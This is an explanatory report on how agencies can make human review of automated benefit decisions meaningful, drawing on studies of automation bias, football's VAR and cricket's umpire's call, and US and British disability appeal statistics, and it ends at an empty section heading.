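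A 2025 review of research on explanations, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Several of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and were paid to finish quickly. The evidence for bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks resembling their own jobs. This suggests that an experienced benefits assessor may do better than many experiments imply, if her employer lets her work as an expert would.

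Heavy caseloads can deprive a reviewer of the chance to correct a wrong decision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested labels. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. Those who viewed AI more favourably also corrected fewer mistakes.

The experiment did not vary caseloads, but they could have a similar effect. Suppose a reviewer must close 14 appeals in a seven-hour day. Reading each file takes 20 minutes, which leaves her 140 minutes. Confirming a refusal takes one click, but reversing it takes 40 minutes of paperwork. She has time for three reversals a day, but if 40 per cent of the refusals are wrong, she should be making five or six.

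The agency could fix much of this without replacing the reviewer. It could require a short written reason for either result, have someone else do the paperwork for reversals, and stop counting a confirmed refusal as more productive than a reversed one. More time alone might not be enough, because a reviewer who trusts the model has little reason to use the extra time.

### Hiding the first decision

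The agency could also make every appeal a *blind review*, hiding the first decision from the reviewer, as in the earlier test of 200 appeals.

Blind reviews are likely to be more independent. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research in which people relied less on AI advice when they had to decide before seeing it. Morin and colleagues also found that exam reviewers stayed close to a mark they could see.

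A reviewer who never sees the first decision can't tell whether it rested on a misread rule, so she can't report the fault. She may also overlook a relevant document that the first officer found. And if the agency's standard of review requires her to uphold a reasonable refusal, she has to read it to know whether it was reasonable.

The agency can get most of the benefits of both hiding and showing the original decision by splitting the review into two stages. The reviewer first reads the evidence and records a provisional decision with reasons. The software then shows her the original decision, and she records a final one, explaining any change.

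Suppose a reviewer disagrees with 80 of 200 refusals before seeing the model's reasoning and with only 30 afterwards. If her notes show that she had missed a rule or a document in the other 50 cases, the model's reasoning helped her. If she wrote only "score supports refusal", she was probably deferring to the model. In an ordinary review, the agency would see the 30 reversals but not know about the other 50 cases.

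The staged review takes longer and would be unnecessary for a simple wage dispute. Showing the reviewer an explanation of the first decision can increase her reliance on it, but *Trusting the Tool* also cites evidence that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is much easier than working it out alone. A reviewer can check the notice that lists $1,900 from Harbour Foods against a termination letter in a minute, but checking a model's finding that a man with back pain scores 62 out of 100 for "ability to work" is not much easier than assessing him herself. The agency should therefore show the reviewer the disputed entry in wage cases and hide the score at the start of medical ones.

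### What affected people want

People's preferences are a separate question from accuracy. A claimant may dislike a more accurate procedure and prefer a human who makes more mistakes.

*Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) reports a *conjoint experiment*, in which 1,919 American job seekers each made eight choices, each between two hypothetical hiring systems with randomly varied features. The table shows how much each feature changed the chance that people chose a system.

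| Feature | Change in chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | +28.7 |
| AI screens applicants and a human decides among the rest, instead of AI alone | +25.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | +28.5 |
| Human re-review after a rejection | +15.6 |
| Option of a human evaluation from the start | +12.9 |
| Meaningful explanation | +12.8 |
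| Independent bias audit | +6.8 |

Applicants valued having a human involved about as much as a two-thirds cut in the system's wrongful rejections. They also valued the right to a human re-review, but only about half as much.

People valued an appeal almost equally whether the system wrongly rejected 10 or 30 per cent of qualified applicants. If they wanted appeals only to correct mistakes, they should have valued them more at the higher error rate. Wang and colleagues consider this consistent with people valuing a procedure partly for its own sake, which fits Metikoš and van Domselaar's distinction between the instrumental and intrinsic value of contesting. But the descriptions did not include how well the appeals worked, so people may have assumed that a company with a bad model would also run bad appeals.

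An agency also shouldn't treat applicants' preferences as a measure of quality. Applicants liked having the AI screen first almost as much as having a human decide every case, even though no human sees the applicants the AI rejects, who most need human involvement. They made these choices in a survey, where appeals cost nothing and caused no delay.

Wang and colleagues cite two relevant studies. In a 2024 experiment by Sele and Chugunova, people made automated decisions less accurate when they intervened. In a 2022 study by Lyons and colleagues, rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who carried it out. A slow outside panel might therefore disappoint a claimant who would have accepted a quick answer from the agency's own staff.

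Offering an appeal may not improve people's opinion of the original system. *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) describes a large online experiment on social media moderation that tested several forms of appeal. None of them made people see the system as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy than having no appeal. In their written appeals, people objected to the particular decision, but also to automated moderation itself and to inconsistent treatment, which a reviewer of individual posts could do little about.

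People can want the right to appeal without trusting the company that offers it, so this result is consistent with the hiring experiment. Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues followed up with nine design workshops (*Contestability For Content Moderation*, 2021) for 33 people from groups that moderation had often harmed: artists, LGBTQ+ users and people of colour. The participants' designs called for more representation, better communication and more compassion. An organisation could include people from affected groups on a review panel, although the workshops did not test whether this would improve decisions.

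Some people may doubt that any human reviewer will listen to them. Harvard CRCS's *Contestability on the Margins* describes interviews with marginalised applicants for public services in the United States and India, who faced barriers such as fear of contesting a decision and lack of legal knowledge. The researchers question whether adding human review is enough to make an algorithmic decision accountable. A claimant who fears the welfare office may prefer an outside body for reasons unrelated to its error rate.

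### A checklist for meaningful human review

Any organisation can claim in a policy document that its human reviews are meaningful, so an auditor needs records of what reviewers did. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives useful principles for oversight, including training on cases where the system is known to be wrong and a guarantee that overriding the system won't damage the reviewer's career. The checklist turns these principles and the evidence above into items an auditor can look up.

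| Requirement | Record to inspect | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| A different person reviews the case | Staff identity on both decisions | The same officer made both |
| The reviewer has the evidence | Access log for the file and the claimant's new documents | She decided before opening them |
| She has enough time | Time spent on each file, and daily targets | Complex files closed in a few minutes |
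| She is competent | Training records and results on cases with known errors | No test, or a test she can pass by agreeing with the model |
| She has authority | Reversals that took effect on her decision | Reversals need a manager's approval but confirmations do not |
| She can disagree safely | Appraisal and bonus rules | Reversals lower her productivity score |
| She forms her own view | Time-stamped provisional decision | None exists, or it always matches the final one |
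| She answers the claimant | Reasons that address the disputed fact or judgement | The same paragraph appears in most letters |
| The result changes something | Date of payment or corrected record | A successful claimant's file still contains the error |

An auditor should treat warning signs as reasons to investigate. A five-minute review may be thorough if the dispute concerns one date, and a provisional decision may match the final one because the reviewer was right. Access logs can show that the reviewer opened a document, but not that she read it.

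The share of decisions that reviewers overturn is hard to interpret on its own. If they reverse 2 per cent, the model may be excellent, or the reviewers may be confirming decisions without checking them properly. An auditor can tell the difference by adding 50 invented claims to the queue, each with an error that a careful reader would catch, such as a termination letter that contradicts the wage record. If reviewers catch 47, the low reversal rate more likely reflects good first decisions. If they catch 12, the auditor can infer very little about the model from that rate, because the reviewers are missing errors even when the proof is in the file.

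## Setting how wrong a decision must be before it is changed

A reviewer at a benefits agency reads a refused back-pain claim and thinks she would have granted it, though she can see why someone else might refuse. Whether she should reverse the refusal depends on the standard of review. Letting her reverse any decision she disagrees with will correct more wrong refusals but also overturn more right ones, while limiting her to plain mistakes will leave many wrong refusals in place.

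### What each standard asks of the reviewer

Suppose the agency awards points for how much a condition limits someone's work, and a claimant needs 10 to qualify. An officer gave 8 points to the man with back pain.

In a fresh review, the reviewer scores the evidence herself and grants the claim if she arrives at 11.

Under a *clear-error* standard, she also forms her own view, but she changes the decision only if she has what the US Supreme Court in 1948 called a "definite and firm conviction that a mistake has been committed". If she thinks 11 is slightly better than 8, she has no such conviction, so the refusal stands. She would have one if the officer had given no points for walking when the medical notes say the man can't cross a room.

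Under a *reasonableness* standard, she asks whether a competent officer could have reached 8 on this evidence, much as England's exam reviewers ask about a mark. She doesn't need a score of her own. Canada's Supreme Court held in 2019 that courts reviewing officials' decisions should look at the reasons as well as the result. On that approach, if the officer had ignored an important hospital scan, she could set aside the 8 even though it might be correct. She would then usually send the claim back for a new decision instead of making one herself.

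One appeal can call for more than one standard of review. American appeal courts generally decide questions of law afresh but change a trial judge's findings of fact only for clear error, partly because the trial judge heard the witnesses. By the same logic, an agency reviewer should decide afresh whether a back payment counts as monthly income, since she can read the rule as well as anyone. She might defer to an officer who interviewed a claimant about his pain.

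### When deference leaves fewer mistakes

In an invented example, an agency receives 1,000 appeals, each with one right answer, and its reviewers are right 85 per cent of the time. Under fresh review, they get 150 cases wrong, however many of the first decisions were wrong. Under a clear-error rule, the same reviewers correct 40 per cent of the wrong decisions and wrongly change 1 per cent of the right ones, because they change a decision only when they are most confident that it is wrong.

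| Appealed decisions that were wrong | Wrong results with no review | After fresh review | After clear-error review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (5%) | 50 | 150 | 40 |
| 100 (10%) | 100 | 150 | 69 |
| 237 (about 24%) | 237 | 150 | 150 |
| 300 (30%) | 300 | 150 | 187 |
| 500 (50%) | 500 | 150 | 305 |

If 10 per cent of the decisions are wrong, the clear-error rule leaves 60 of the wrong ones in place and overturns 9 correct ones. Fresh review corrects 85 but overturns 135 correct ones, so the agency ends up with more mistakes than if it had heard no appeals. If 30 per cent are wrong, the clear-error rule leaves 180 wrong decisions in place and overturns 7 correct ones, and fresh review results in fewer mistakes overall.

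The break-even point follows from four quantities. Let *w* be the share of appealed decisions that were wrong and *q* the reviewers' accuracy in a fresh review. Let *c* be the share of wrong decisions that the clear-error rule corrects and *s* the share of right ones it spoils. Fresh review leaves a share 1 − *q* wrong, and the clear-error rule leaves *w*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *w*)*s*. The two are equal when:

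*w* = (1 − *q* − *s*) / (1 − *c* − *s*)

Here that is 0.14 / 0.59, or about 24 per cent. If reviewers were right 95 per cent of the time and the other figures stayed the same, it would fall to about 7 per cent.

The agency needs to use the error rate among *appealed* decisions for *w*. If it used the 5 per cent error rate among all refusals when the rate among appealed decisions was 30 per cent, as in an earlier example, it would choose the clear-error rule and end up with 187 wrong results instead of 150.

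Counting mistakes also treats them as equally bad. All the appealed decisions were refusals, so upholding a wrong one leaves an eligible person without money, while overturning a correct one pays somebody who doesn't qualify. If 10 per cent of the refusals are wrong, fresh review leaves 15 people wrongly refused and 135 wrongly paid, while the clear-error rule leaves 60 wrongly refused and 9 wrongly paid. Fresh review therefore does less harm overall if a wrongful refusal is more than 2.8 times as harmful as a wrongful payment, even though it makes more than twice as many mistakes.

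### Football's "clear and obvious error"

Football has been testing a clear-error rule for a decade. The International Football Association Board (IFAB), which writes the sport's laws, approved live experiments with a video assistant referee (VAR) in March 2016. According to IFAB's *Video assistant referees (VARs) experiment*, officials were to ask "was the decision clearly wrong?" rather than "was the decision correct?", because aiming for 100 per cent accuracy would cause long stoppages and destroy the flow of the game.

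IFAB's *Video Assistant Referee (VAR) protocol*, the current version, keeps that threshold under the name "clear and obvious error". A review goes as follows.

1. The referee makes a decision as if there were no video. He may not leave a difficult call to the VAR.
2. The VAR, a match official with independent access to the broadcast footage, checks every potential goal, penalty and red card. Teams don't request reviews, as they do in baseball.
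3. If the VAR finds no clear and obvious error and no serious missed incident, he usually says nothing to the referee.
4. If he finds a probable one, he tells the referee, who decides whether to start a review.
5. For a fact, such as where a foul took place, the referee usually relies on the VAR's description. For a judgement, such as the force of a tackle, he normally watches the footage himself on a pitchside screen. Officials should generally use slow motion only for facts and normal speed for judging intensity.
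6. The referee makes the final decision. He has no time limit, but once play has restarted he can go back only for mistaken identity or a few serious offences, such as violent conduct.

The word "clear" still needs a test. In England's top division, as the Premier League's *VAR* explains, the referee tells the VAR what he saw, and the VAR can recommend a change if the footage doesn't match. If the referee thought the defender touched the ball and the replay shows that he missed it, the decision can be corrected. If the referee saw the same contact as the VAR but thought it too light for a foul, there is much less to correct. The test turns some disputes about judgement into disputes about fact, but it works only because the referee can explain his decision.

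The threshold matters less when the dispute is about a fact. When a linesman wrongly ruled Manchester City's Joško Gvardiol offside in August 2026, the VAR corrected the call without having to judge how unreasonable the mistake was. But officials can mistake a question of judgement for one of fact. In August 2024 a VAR cancelled a late Bournemouth goal for handball without sending the referee to the screen, because he considered the handball a matter of fact. The Independent's *Premier League reveals the four interventions VAR has got wrong this season* reports that the league's review panel thought the goal should have stood.

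IFAB at first limited VAR to goals, penalties, direct red cards and mistaken identity. Mistakes outside those categories stood, however clear they were. Goal's *Four more Premier League referee errors identified* reports that in the 2025–26 season a referee wrongly sent off Leeds United's Gabriel Gudmundsson with a second yellow card, and the VAR could not intervene. IFAB's *Changes to the Laws of the Game 2026/27* made clearly incorrect second yellows reviewable. Officials can now also move a card to the right player when the offender was on the other team, and competitions may let them correct an obviously wrong corner kick decision if they can do so immediately. Under IFAB's *Circular no. 34* (2026), competitions can also apply to test reviews of fouls that attackers commit before a corner or free kick is taken.

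While IFAB was widening the list of incidents, UEFA, European football's governing body, complained that officials intervened too readily. "I believe we forgot the reason why VAR was introduced," its refereeing director, Roberto Rosetti, said in February, according to Associated Press' *Let's avoid microscopic VAR intervention, says UEFA referees' chief* (2026). He pointed out that anyone watching in very slow motion "can find a lot of things". That summer, refereeing chiefs from all 55 European associations agreed that the VAR should step in only when a decision is "blatantly incorrect" or the referee has missed a clear incident. They also said that a long review is often a sign that the original decision was not clearly wrong, according to UEFA's *European football aligns on refereeing matters ahead of 2026/27 season* (2026). The two changes are compatible because choosing which decisions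 officials can review is separate from choosing how wrong a decision must be before it is changed.

A benefits agency shouldn't copy UEFA's inference that a long review means the mistake wasn't clear. A reviewer may need an hour to find one wrong date in a 300-page file, but the mistake will be obvious once she finds it. UEFA's video library would be a better idea to copy. UEFA (2026) has opened a collection of more than 100 videos, called Clear Line, showing when the VAR should and should not intervene. The word "clear" means little to reviewers until they see examples of what other people have counted as clear. An agency could build a similar collection from closed appeals with the names removed.

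### Two votes on each incident

The Premier League's Key Match Incidents Panel judges how well officials apply the threshold. According to the league, the panel has five members: three former players or coaches, one person from the league and one from the referees' organisation. They vote on whether the referee's decision was correct. If they judge it incorrect, they vote again on whether it was a clear and obvious error. The panel can therefore find that a referee was wrong but that the VAR was right not to intervene.

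After Brentford played West Ham in May 2026, a Premier League panel decided that the referee had wrongly denied a penalty but that the mistake didn't warrant a video review. Brentford's Yehor Yarmolyuk had slipped and brought down Pablo in the penalty area. The panel voted 3–2 that it was a penalty but 4–1 against a video review, according to Adomonline's *Three more VAR errors confirmed by Premier League panel*. The two votes are compatible, since a mistake can hardly be obvious if two of five trained observers don't think it was one.

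Gulf News' *Premier League refereeing errors reach joint-record high after controversial decisions* describes harder cases from a round of matches in November 2026. All five panel members thought the referee should not have given Crystal Palace a late penalty against Liverpool, yet the panel still supported the VAR for leaving it. People can agree that a decision was wrong without thinking it was a serious mistake. In another match, the panel voted 3–2 that a goal should not have stood because the ball had probably hit the hand of Everton's Thierno Barry, but all five agreed that the footage was not conclusive enough for the VAR to cancel it. The doubt there was about what had happened, not how serious the error was. A standard of review should state whether it refers to the seriousness of an error or the strength of the evidence for it, because serious errors are not always easier to prove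 than trivial ones.

The panel counted 25 VAR errors in 2025–26, 18 the season before, 31 in 2023–24 and 38 in 2022–23, according to totals seen by BBC Sport and reported by MyJoyOnline. These totals exclude wrong decisions that the VAR was right to leave alone, which are more common. Goal reported that by March 2026 the panel had counted 54 mistakes that season, of which 18 were VAR errors. The other 36 were referees' mistakes that fell below the threshold or outside the VAR's powers. Officials had made 83 video interventions, and the panel thought only three were incorrect. This resembles the invented clear-error rule, which overturns very few right decisions and leaves many wrong ones in place.

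The panel's accuracy figures need careful reading for the same reason. Goal's *Panel KMI putuskan Arsenal keliru tak diberi penalti melawan Hull* reports that the panel judged 85 per cent of on-field decisions correct across 223 incidents in the first ten rounds of 2026–27, and 97 per cent once VAR interventions were included. That would leave only about seven wrong final decisions, but there were at least ten. Six wrong decisions stood in the tenth round alone. Sports Illustrated's *2026–27 Premier League Table Without VAR Errors* counts three from earlier rounds that both the referee and the VAR got wrong, and in the opening round Brighton were not given a penalty that the panel thought they deserved. The 97 per cent therefore seems to count a wrong decision as correct if the VAR was right not to change it.

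The Premier League's *2026 27 KMI Panel Matchweek 1* (2026) shows, on a small scale, that reviewers can follow the standard for changing a decision and still leave a wrong one in place. The panel judged the video assistant referee correct in all 29 incidents, although it had voted 4–1 that Brighton should have had their penalty. A benefits agency could produce an equally flattering figure by reporting how often its reviewers followed the standard, so it should also publish its best estimate of how many final decisions were right.

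The panel's verdicts are judgements too. It voted unanimously on 27 of those 29 incidents, but its members discuss the clips before voting, so their agreement is weaker evidence than five separate opinions would be. In November they split 3–2 over whether Leeds's Jayden Bogle deserved a red card for a tackle, and replacing one member could have added another error to the season's total. The rise from 18 to 25 errors could also be chance, since counts this small vary from year to year even if officials perform equally well.

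### What supporters think of it

Supporters mostly dislike VAR but disagree about whether to keep it. YouGov's *Premier League fans still say VAR is working badly* reports that 59 per cent said it had worked badly, but only 18 per cent wanted to abandon it. RTÉ's *Survey reveals overall negative perception of VAR* adds that 68 per cent of the sample, 434 adults who regularly watch the league's matches, preferred to keep VAR with changes. Yet a 2026 poll by the Football Supporters' Association, reported in Daily Sabah's *Over 75% of Premier League fans want VAR out* (2026), found that 75.7 per cent opposed its use.

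The two surveys reached different people. The Association's online poll drew nearly 8,000 responses, mostly from people who attend at least 15 matches a season, according to *VAR blasted as football fans call for system to be scrapped* (Otway, 2026). These fans sit through the stoppages in the stadium, and people with strong feelings are probably more likely to answer such a poll. YouGov also let people choose to keep VAR with changes, and many who were unhappy with it did.

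The Anglo-Celt's *Matchgoing Premier League fans overwhelmingly against VAR* reports that more than 93 per cent of the Association's respondents supported goal-line technology. This technology determines one fact, whether the ball crossed the line, almost at once. Nearly six in ten of YouGov's respondents thought VAR worked badly for penalties, which usually require judgement. Supporters seem more willing to accept a quick correction of fact than a second opinion. But the published results don't show whether they want a higher threshold for changing decisions, fewer kinds of review, or just shorter delays.

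### Cricket's "umpire's call"

Cricket has a numerical standard of review. A batter can be out *leg before wicket* (lbw) if the ball hits his leg and would otherwise have hit the wicket (three upright stumps with two small bails on top). The umpire has to estimate where the ball would have gone. If a team asks for a review, a tracking system predicts that path.

If the other conditions for lbw are met, the batter is out when the system predicts that more than half the ball would have hit the wicket, and not out when it predicts a complete miss, whatever the umpire decided. If it predicts that half the ball or less would have hit, the umpire's original decision stands. This result is called *umpire's call*.

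The International Cricket Council (ICC) has enlarged the target zone twice. It extended the zone to the outer edges of the outside stumps in 2016 and raised its upper limit from the bottom of the bails to the top in 2021, according to Sportskeeda's *ICC makes key changes to LBW reviews, but sticks with “Umpire’s Call”*. Both changes allow the system to overrule more "not out" decisions. ESPNcricinfo's *ICC cricket committee makes key change to lbw reviews in DRS* quotes Anil Kumble, who headed the ICC's cricket committee, defending the decision to keep umpire's call. He said reviews should correct clear errors while preserving the umpire's role, "bearing in mind the element of prediction involved with the technology".

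Kumble's two reasons could justify margins of different sizes, and any margin beyond what uncertainty justifies is there to protect the umpire's authority. A cricket ball is about 7.2 centimetres wide, so half a ball is 3.6 centimetres. If, for example, prediction errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, a ball predicted to hit with exactly half its width would miss about once in 6,000 times, and uncertainty alone could not justify so wide a margin. With a standard deviation of 3 centimetres, it would miss about 12 per cent of the time, and the margin would look more sensible.

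The most common objection to umpire's call is that identical balls can produce different results. When 40 per cent of the ball would have hit the stumps, the batter is out if the umpire gave him out and safe otherwise. But abolishing umpire's call would move the argument to the edge of the stumps, where the system can barely distinguish a graze from a miss. A more serious objection is that umpire's call applies to the balls umpires find hardest to judge by eye, so the umpire's decision may add little information. If so, the rule is mostly a tie-breaker, and cricket could instead break ties in the batter's favour.

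Umpire's call can apply even when the umpire on the field never ruled on the question under review. Sometimes an umpire gives a batter out caught, and the replay shows that the ball hit his pad and never touched the bat. The television umpire then checks for lbw, as Wisden's *ICC playing conditions* explains. Since a rule change in 2025, the batter is out if the result of that check is umpire's call, according to ESPNcricinfo's *Stop clock for Tests, no ball change after use of saliva*. A benefits agency could similarly refuse a woman's claim because of her wages and then, after she proves that the wage record is wrong, argue that her savings may be over the limit. A reviewer should give that argument no deference, because nobody has decided the claim on that ground.

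### Matching the standard to the automated decision

Football and cricket both defer to the person who made the first decision, and cricket does so even against a machine's prediction. An agency that told reviewers to uphold a model's refusal unless it was clearly wrong would be deferring to the machine, and the usual reasons for deference don't support that very well. A trial judge has heard the witnesses and a referee has stood near the tackle, but a model has only its input data, which the reviewer can normally read too. An officer can also explain why he awarded 8 points, whereas a model's score of 41 out of 100 comes with no reasoning, so a reviewer can't apply a reasonableness standard to it in the ordinary way.

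Deference is also more dangerous when the same fault affects many files. If a model slightly undervalues back pain, each refusal may look defensible on its own, and a clear-error rule would let them all stand. Reviewers already tend to follow software without being told to, and a formal rule would give them another reason to do so.

The best argument for deferring to a machine is the break-even arithmetic, which is the same whether a person or a program made the first decision. An agency whose model is wrong less often than the break-even point has a reasonable case for a clear-error rule. But it would need to measure the model's error rate on appealed cases of the same kind, and it could often do better by giving reviewers more evidence and time. The model's past accuracy is also a poor guide when a claimant sends a document the model never had.

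By default, a competent person should review most serious automated decisions afresh, deferring to the original decision only where the agency can justify doing so. The table applies this default to particular disputes.

| Dispute | Suitable standard | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong data, such as old wages | Fresh review of the fact, then a recalculation | The reviewer can check the record |
| A rule the software misapplies, such as the one on back payments | Fresh review | The reviewer can read the rule, and the same fault affects other people |
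| A measurement too close to a cutoff to be reliable | A published margin based on tested error, within which a person decides | The measurement can't settle which side of the line the case falls on |
| A model's assessment of "ability to work" | Fresh review by a qualified assessor | No person has yet made the judgement |
| An officer's assessment after an interview, with written reasons | Reasonableness | The officer had information the file may lack, and the reviewer can test the reasons |
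| Low-stakes decisions in large numbers, such as hiding a comment as spam | Clear error, if tests put the share of wrong appealed decisions below the break-even point | Fresh review could add mistakes, and a wrong result does little harm |

The margin for measurements should apply to everyone with a borderline result, including people who don't appeal. It will create new cutoffs, but a claimant just inside the margin gets a human decision instead of an automatic refusal.

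If an agency adopts a deferential standard, its reviewers should say both what they would have decided and whether the standard lets them change the result, as the football panel does. In the invented example with 10 per cent of decisions wrong, reviewers would have decided 220 of the 1,000 cases differently but changed only 49. If those 49 were all among the 220, 171 refusals stood under the standard even though the reviewer disagreed. Of those, 126 were right and 45 were wrong. The agency could estimate this split by sending a sample of the 171 to its best assessors.

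## Arranging several levels of review

Another level of review is worth having only if it can do something the last one couldn't. Suppose the man with back pain asks the benefits agency for a reconsideration and loses. The agency could end the matter there or let him go on to a tribunal. The agency's reviewer read a file, but a tribunal could meet him and ask whether he can still walk the day after he carries his shopping home. It could also accept a hospital scan that arrived too late for the reconsideration, and its members don't answer to the agency's managers. A higher court could settle what "unable to work" means for every claimant.

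Each level also takes time, and some people with good claims drop out between levels. They may miss the deadline, run out of money or assume that two refusals can't both be wrong.

### How many people drop out

In this invented example, the agency wrongly refuses 100 people. Forty of them ask for a reconsideration, and 10 succeed. Fifteen of the other 30 go on to a tribunal, where 10 succeed. Together, the two levels correct 20 of the 100 refusals. The tribunal finds for two-thirds of the people it hears. At that rate, about 27 people would succeed if all 40 could go straight there.

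The agency could also keep the reconsideration but send every unsuccessful case to the tribunal automatically, unless the claimant withdraws. The table compares the three arrangements using the US Social Security Administration's (SSA's) estimated costs of $900 per reconsideration and $3,600 per hearing. Both figures are given in the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Social Security Administration’s Reconsideration Level of Appeal* (2020).

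| Arrangement | Tribunal hearings | Refusals put right | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration, then a new appeal to the tribunal | 15 | 20 | $90,000 |
| Straight to the tribunal | 40 | 27 | $144,000 |
| Reconsideration, then automatic transfer | 30 | 30 | $144,000 |

Automatic transfer costs as much as direct access, but it corrects slightly more refusals and gets 10 people their money early. The reconsideration itself therefore does little harm, and most of the damage comes from requiring people to appeal a second time. In the United States, private Medicare Advantage plans that uphold a refusal already have to forward it to an outside reviewer.

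These results depend on the tribunal's success rate staying at two-thirds. People who give up may have weaker evidence than those who persist, so automatic transfer might help fewer of them. The 10 who won at reconsideration might all have won at the tribunal too, in which case direct access would correct 30 refusals. Some people would write a letter to the agency but not face a tribunal. If direct access deterred 10 of the 40, it would correct only 20 refusals, the same as the present arrangement. The costs also leave out appeals by people whom the agency rightly refused.

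An agency that knows its own rates can work out whether a compulsory reconsideration is worth keeping. Let *r* be the share of people who succeed at reconsideration, *d* the share of the rest who go on to the tribunal, and *t* the share who succeed there. The two levels correct *r* + (1 − *r*)*dt* of the appealed refusals, and direct access corrects *t*. The two levels correct more if:

*r* > *t*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *dt*)

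If *t* is two-thirds and *d* is one half, reconsideration would have to correct half the refusals, but in the example it corrects only a quarter.

### Social Security disability claims in the United States

The Social Security Administration (SSA) pays benefits to people whose health stops them from working, but state agencies make the first medical decision. A claimant who is refused benefits has 60 days to ask for a reconsideration. The SSA's *Annual Data for Disability Reconsideration Average Processing Time (excludes technical denials)* describes this as a complete review by someone who took no part in the first decision. The reviewer considers new evidence but, in medical cases, does not meet the claimant.

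The next level is a hearing before an administrative law judge, who can question the claimant and any witnesses. The claimant can then appeal to the SSA's Appeals Council and, after that, to the federal courts. These upper levels often return a claim to the judge instead of granting it. In a sample of 275 people who won before a judge in the 2018 fiscal year, the Inspector General found 11 whose claims the Council or a court had sent back.

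The figures for the year to September 2025 come from the Social Security Administration's *Workload and Outcome Measures FY 2025 Actuals*.

| Level | New cases | Pending cases | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First decision | 2,105,000 | 885,000 | 226 days |
| Reconsideration | 648,000 | 370,000 | 241 days |
| Hearing | 414,000 | 281,000 | 284 days |

Someone who went through all three stages at these speeds would wait 751 days, not counting the time taken to file each appeal. First decisions have since become faster, but pending hearings had risen to 358,000 by September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Social Security Disability Backlog Grew by 58,000*.

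Claimants succeed in 16 per cent of reconsiderations and 50 per cent of hearings, according to SSA data reported in Empire Justice Center's *New Bill Would Make Reconsideration Optional*. The Center, a legal-aid group in New York, says many advocates see reconsideration as a "rubber stamp".

The Inspector General tracked what happened to people whose claims were reconsidered in 2015. About 85,000 won and 617,000 lost. Of those who lost, an estimated 14 per cent did nothing more, 12 per cent only filed a new claim, and 74 per cent went to a judge. Some 290,000 eventually got benefits, most of them on appeal. These estimates rest on a random sample of 100 refusals, so the share who gave up could plausibly be between 9 and 21 per cent. Even so, far more people carried on than in the invented example, so the American reconsideration leads to fewer lost claims but more delay.

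### The ten states that dropped reconsideration

In 1999 the SSA stopped requiring reconsideration in ten states (in California, only around Los Angeles), so that refused claimants could go straight to a judge. Its commissioner wanted to spend the savings on better first decisions. The agency restored reconsideration between January 2019 and 2020.

For twenty years, the Social Security Administration (SSA) omitted reconsideration in some states but kept it in others. The effect of omitting it is hard to isolate because the SSA introduced other changes at the same time, including an interview with the claimant before a refusal, and later withdrew those changes. The agency told the Inspector General that it had no information documenting the results.

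The waiting times support both sides of the argument. People who won before a judge in the 2018 fiscal year had waited an average of 845 days since applying in the ten states and 924 days elsewhere, so reconsideration added about 79 days to their wait. But people who won at reconsideration in 2015 had waited only 310 days. The two groups probably had different kinds of claims, since the easiest ones tend to succeed early. The figures for people who won before a judge come from the sample of 275.

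If reconsideration had been sorting good claims from bad ones, judges in states that used it should have seen a noticeably different mix of cases from judges elsewhere. The Administrative Conference of the United States found in 2013 that judges granted benefits in 51 per cent of cases in states with reconsideration and 48 per cent in states without it. When it excluded the cases that judges dismissed, the gap shrank to one percentage point. The Conference advised the SSA to hesitate before bringing reconsideration back.

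The SSA did so partly to shorten the queue for hearings and to treat claimants alike across the country. The Social Security Advisory Board, which examined the decision for Congress, found that a uniform appeals process does not address differences between the state agencies that decide claims. A shorter queue would help everyone in it, but part of the reduction comes from people who stop appealing, some of whom would have won.

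The agency also estimated that restoring reconsideration would save $3.9 billion in programme costs over ten years, a figure the Inspector General did not check. Programme costs are benefit payments, so the estimate mostly reflects people who would not be paid or would be paid for less time. It does not show how many of them were entitled to the money.

The *RECON Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in April, would make reconsideration optional. A claimant with a new scan could choose the cheaper paper review, and one who needed to explain her pain could go straight to a judge. This seems better than either of the SSA's previous arrangements, provided someone tells claimants how often each route succeeds. The bill was still in committee in mid-June.

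### Disability benefits in Britain

Britain's Personal Independence Payment helps people with the extra costs of a disability. Anyone who disputes a decision must first ask the Department for Work and Pensions for a *mandatory reconsideration*. The next level is the First-tier Tribunal, which is independent of the department. A judge there usually sits with a doctor and a member who has experience of disability. Either side can then appeal to the Upper Tribunal, but only to argue that the lower tribunal made a mistake of law. The Upper Tribunal's interpretation binds the department in later cases.

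Benefits and Work's *PIP assessments continue to get tougher* reports that the department completed 91,000 reconsiderations in the latest quarter of the official figures to April 2026 and changed the award in 26 per cent of them. They took 43 days on average, down from 79 a year earlier. *Personal Independence Payment official statistics to April 2026* reports that 34 per cent of reconsiderations of initial decisions led to an appeal. If both rates applied to the same 100 people, at least 40 would get no change and not appeal. The figures don't show how many of the 40 had a good case, but the drop-out rate is much closer to the one in the invented example than to the American one.

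The tribunal is slower and much more favourable to claimants. *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026) reports that the tribunal found for the claimant in 67 per cent of the PIP cases it decided at a hearing between April and June 2026. Social security appeals took an average of 37 weeks, compared with 18 weeks at the start of 2013, according to IFS's *What is driving increases in tribunal backlogs?* About 129,000 appeals were waiting at the end of June 2026, 63 per cent more than a year before, though a data problem may have inflated that count by some 5,000.

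The department's statistics also show that tribunals overturned only 3 per cent of initial PIP decisions. That figure is a share of all decisions, including awards that nobody disputed, so it is compatible with a 67 per cent success rate at hearings.

Many appeals never reach a hearing because the department first changes its decision in the claimant's favour. It did so in 19 per cent of appeals that followed an initial decision and in 45 per cent of those that followed a review of an existing award. Some of these claimants may have sent new documents with their appeals. But all of them had already asked the department to reconsider, and an organisation that reverses its decisions this often after a second request should find out why it didn't do so after the first.

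### Why tribunals reverse so many decisions

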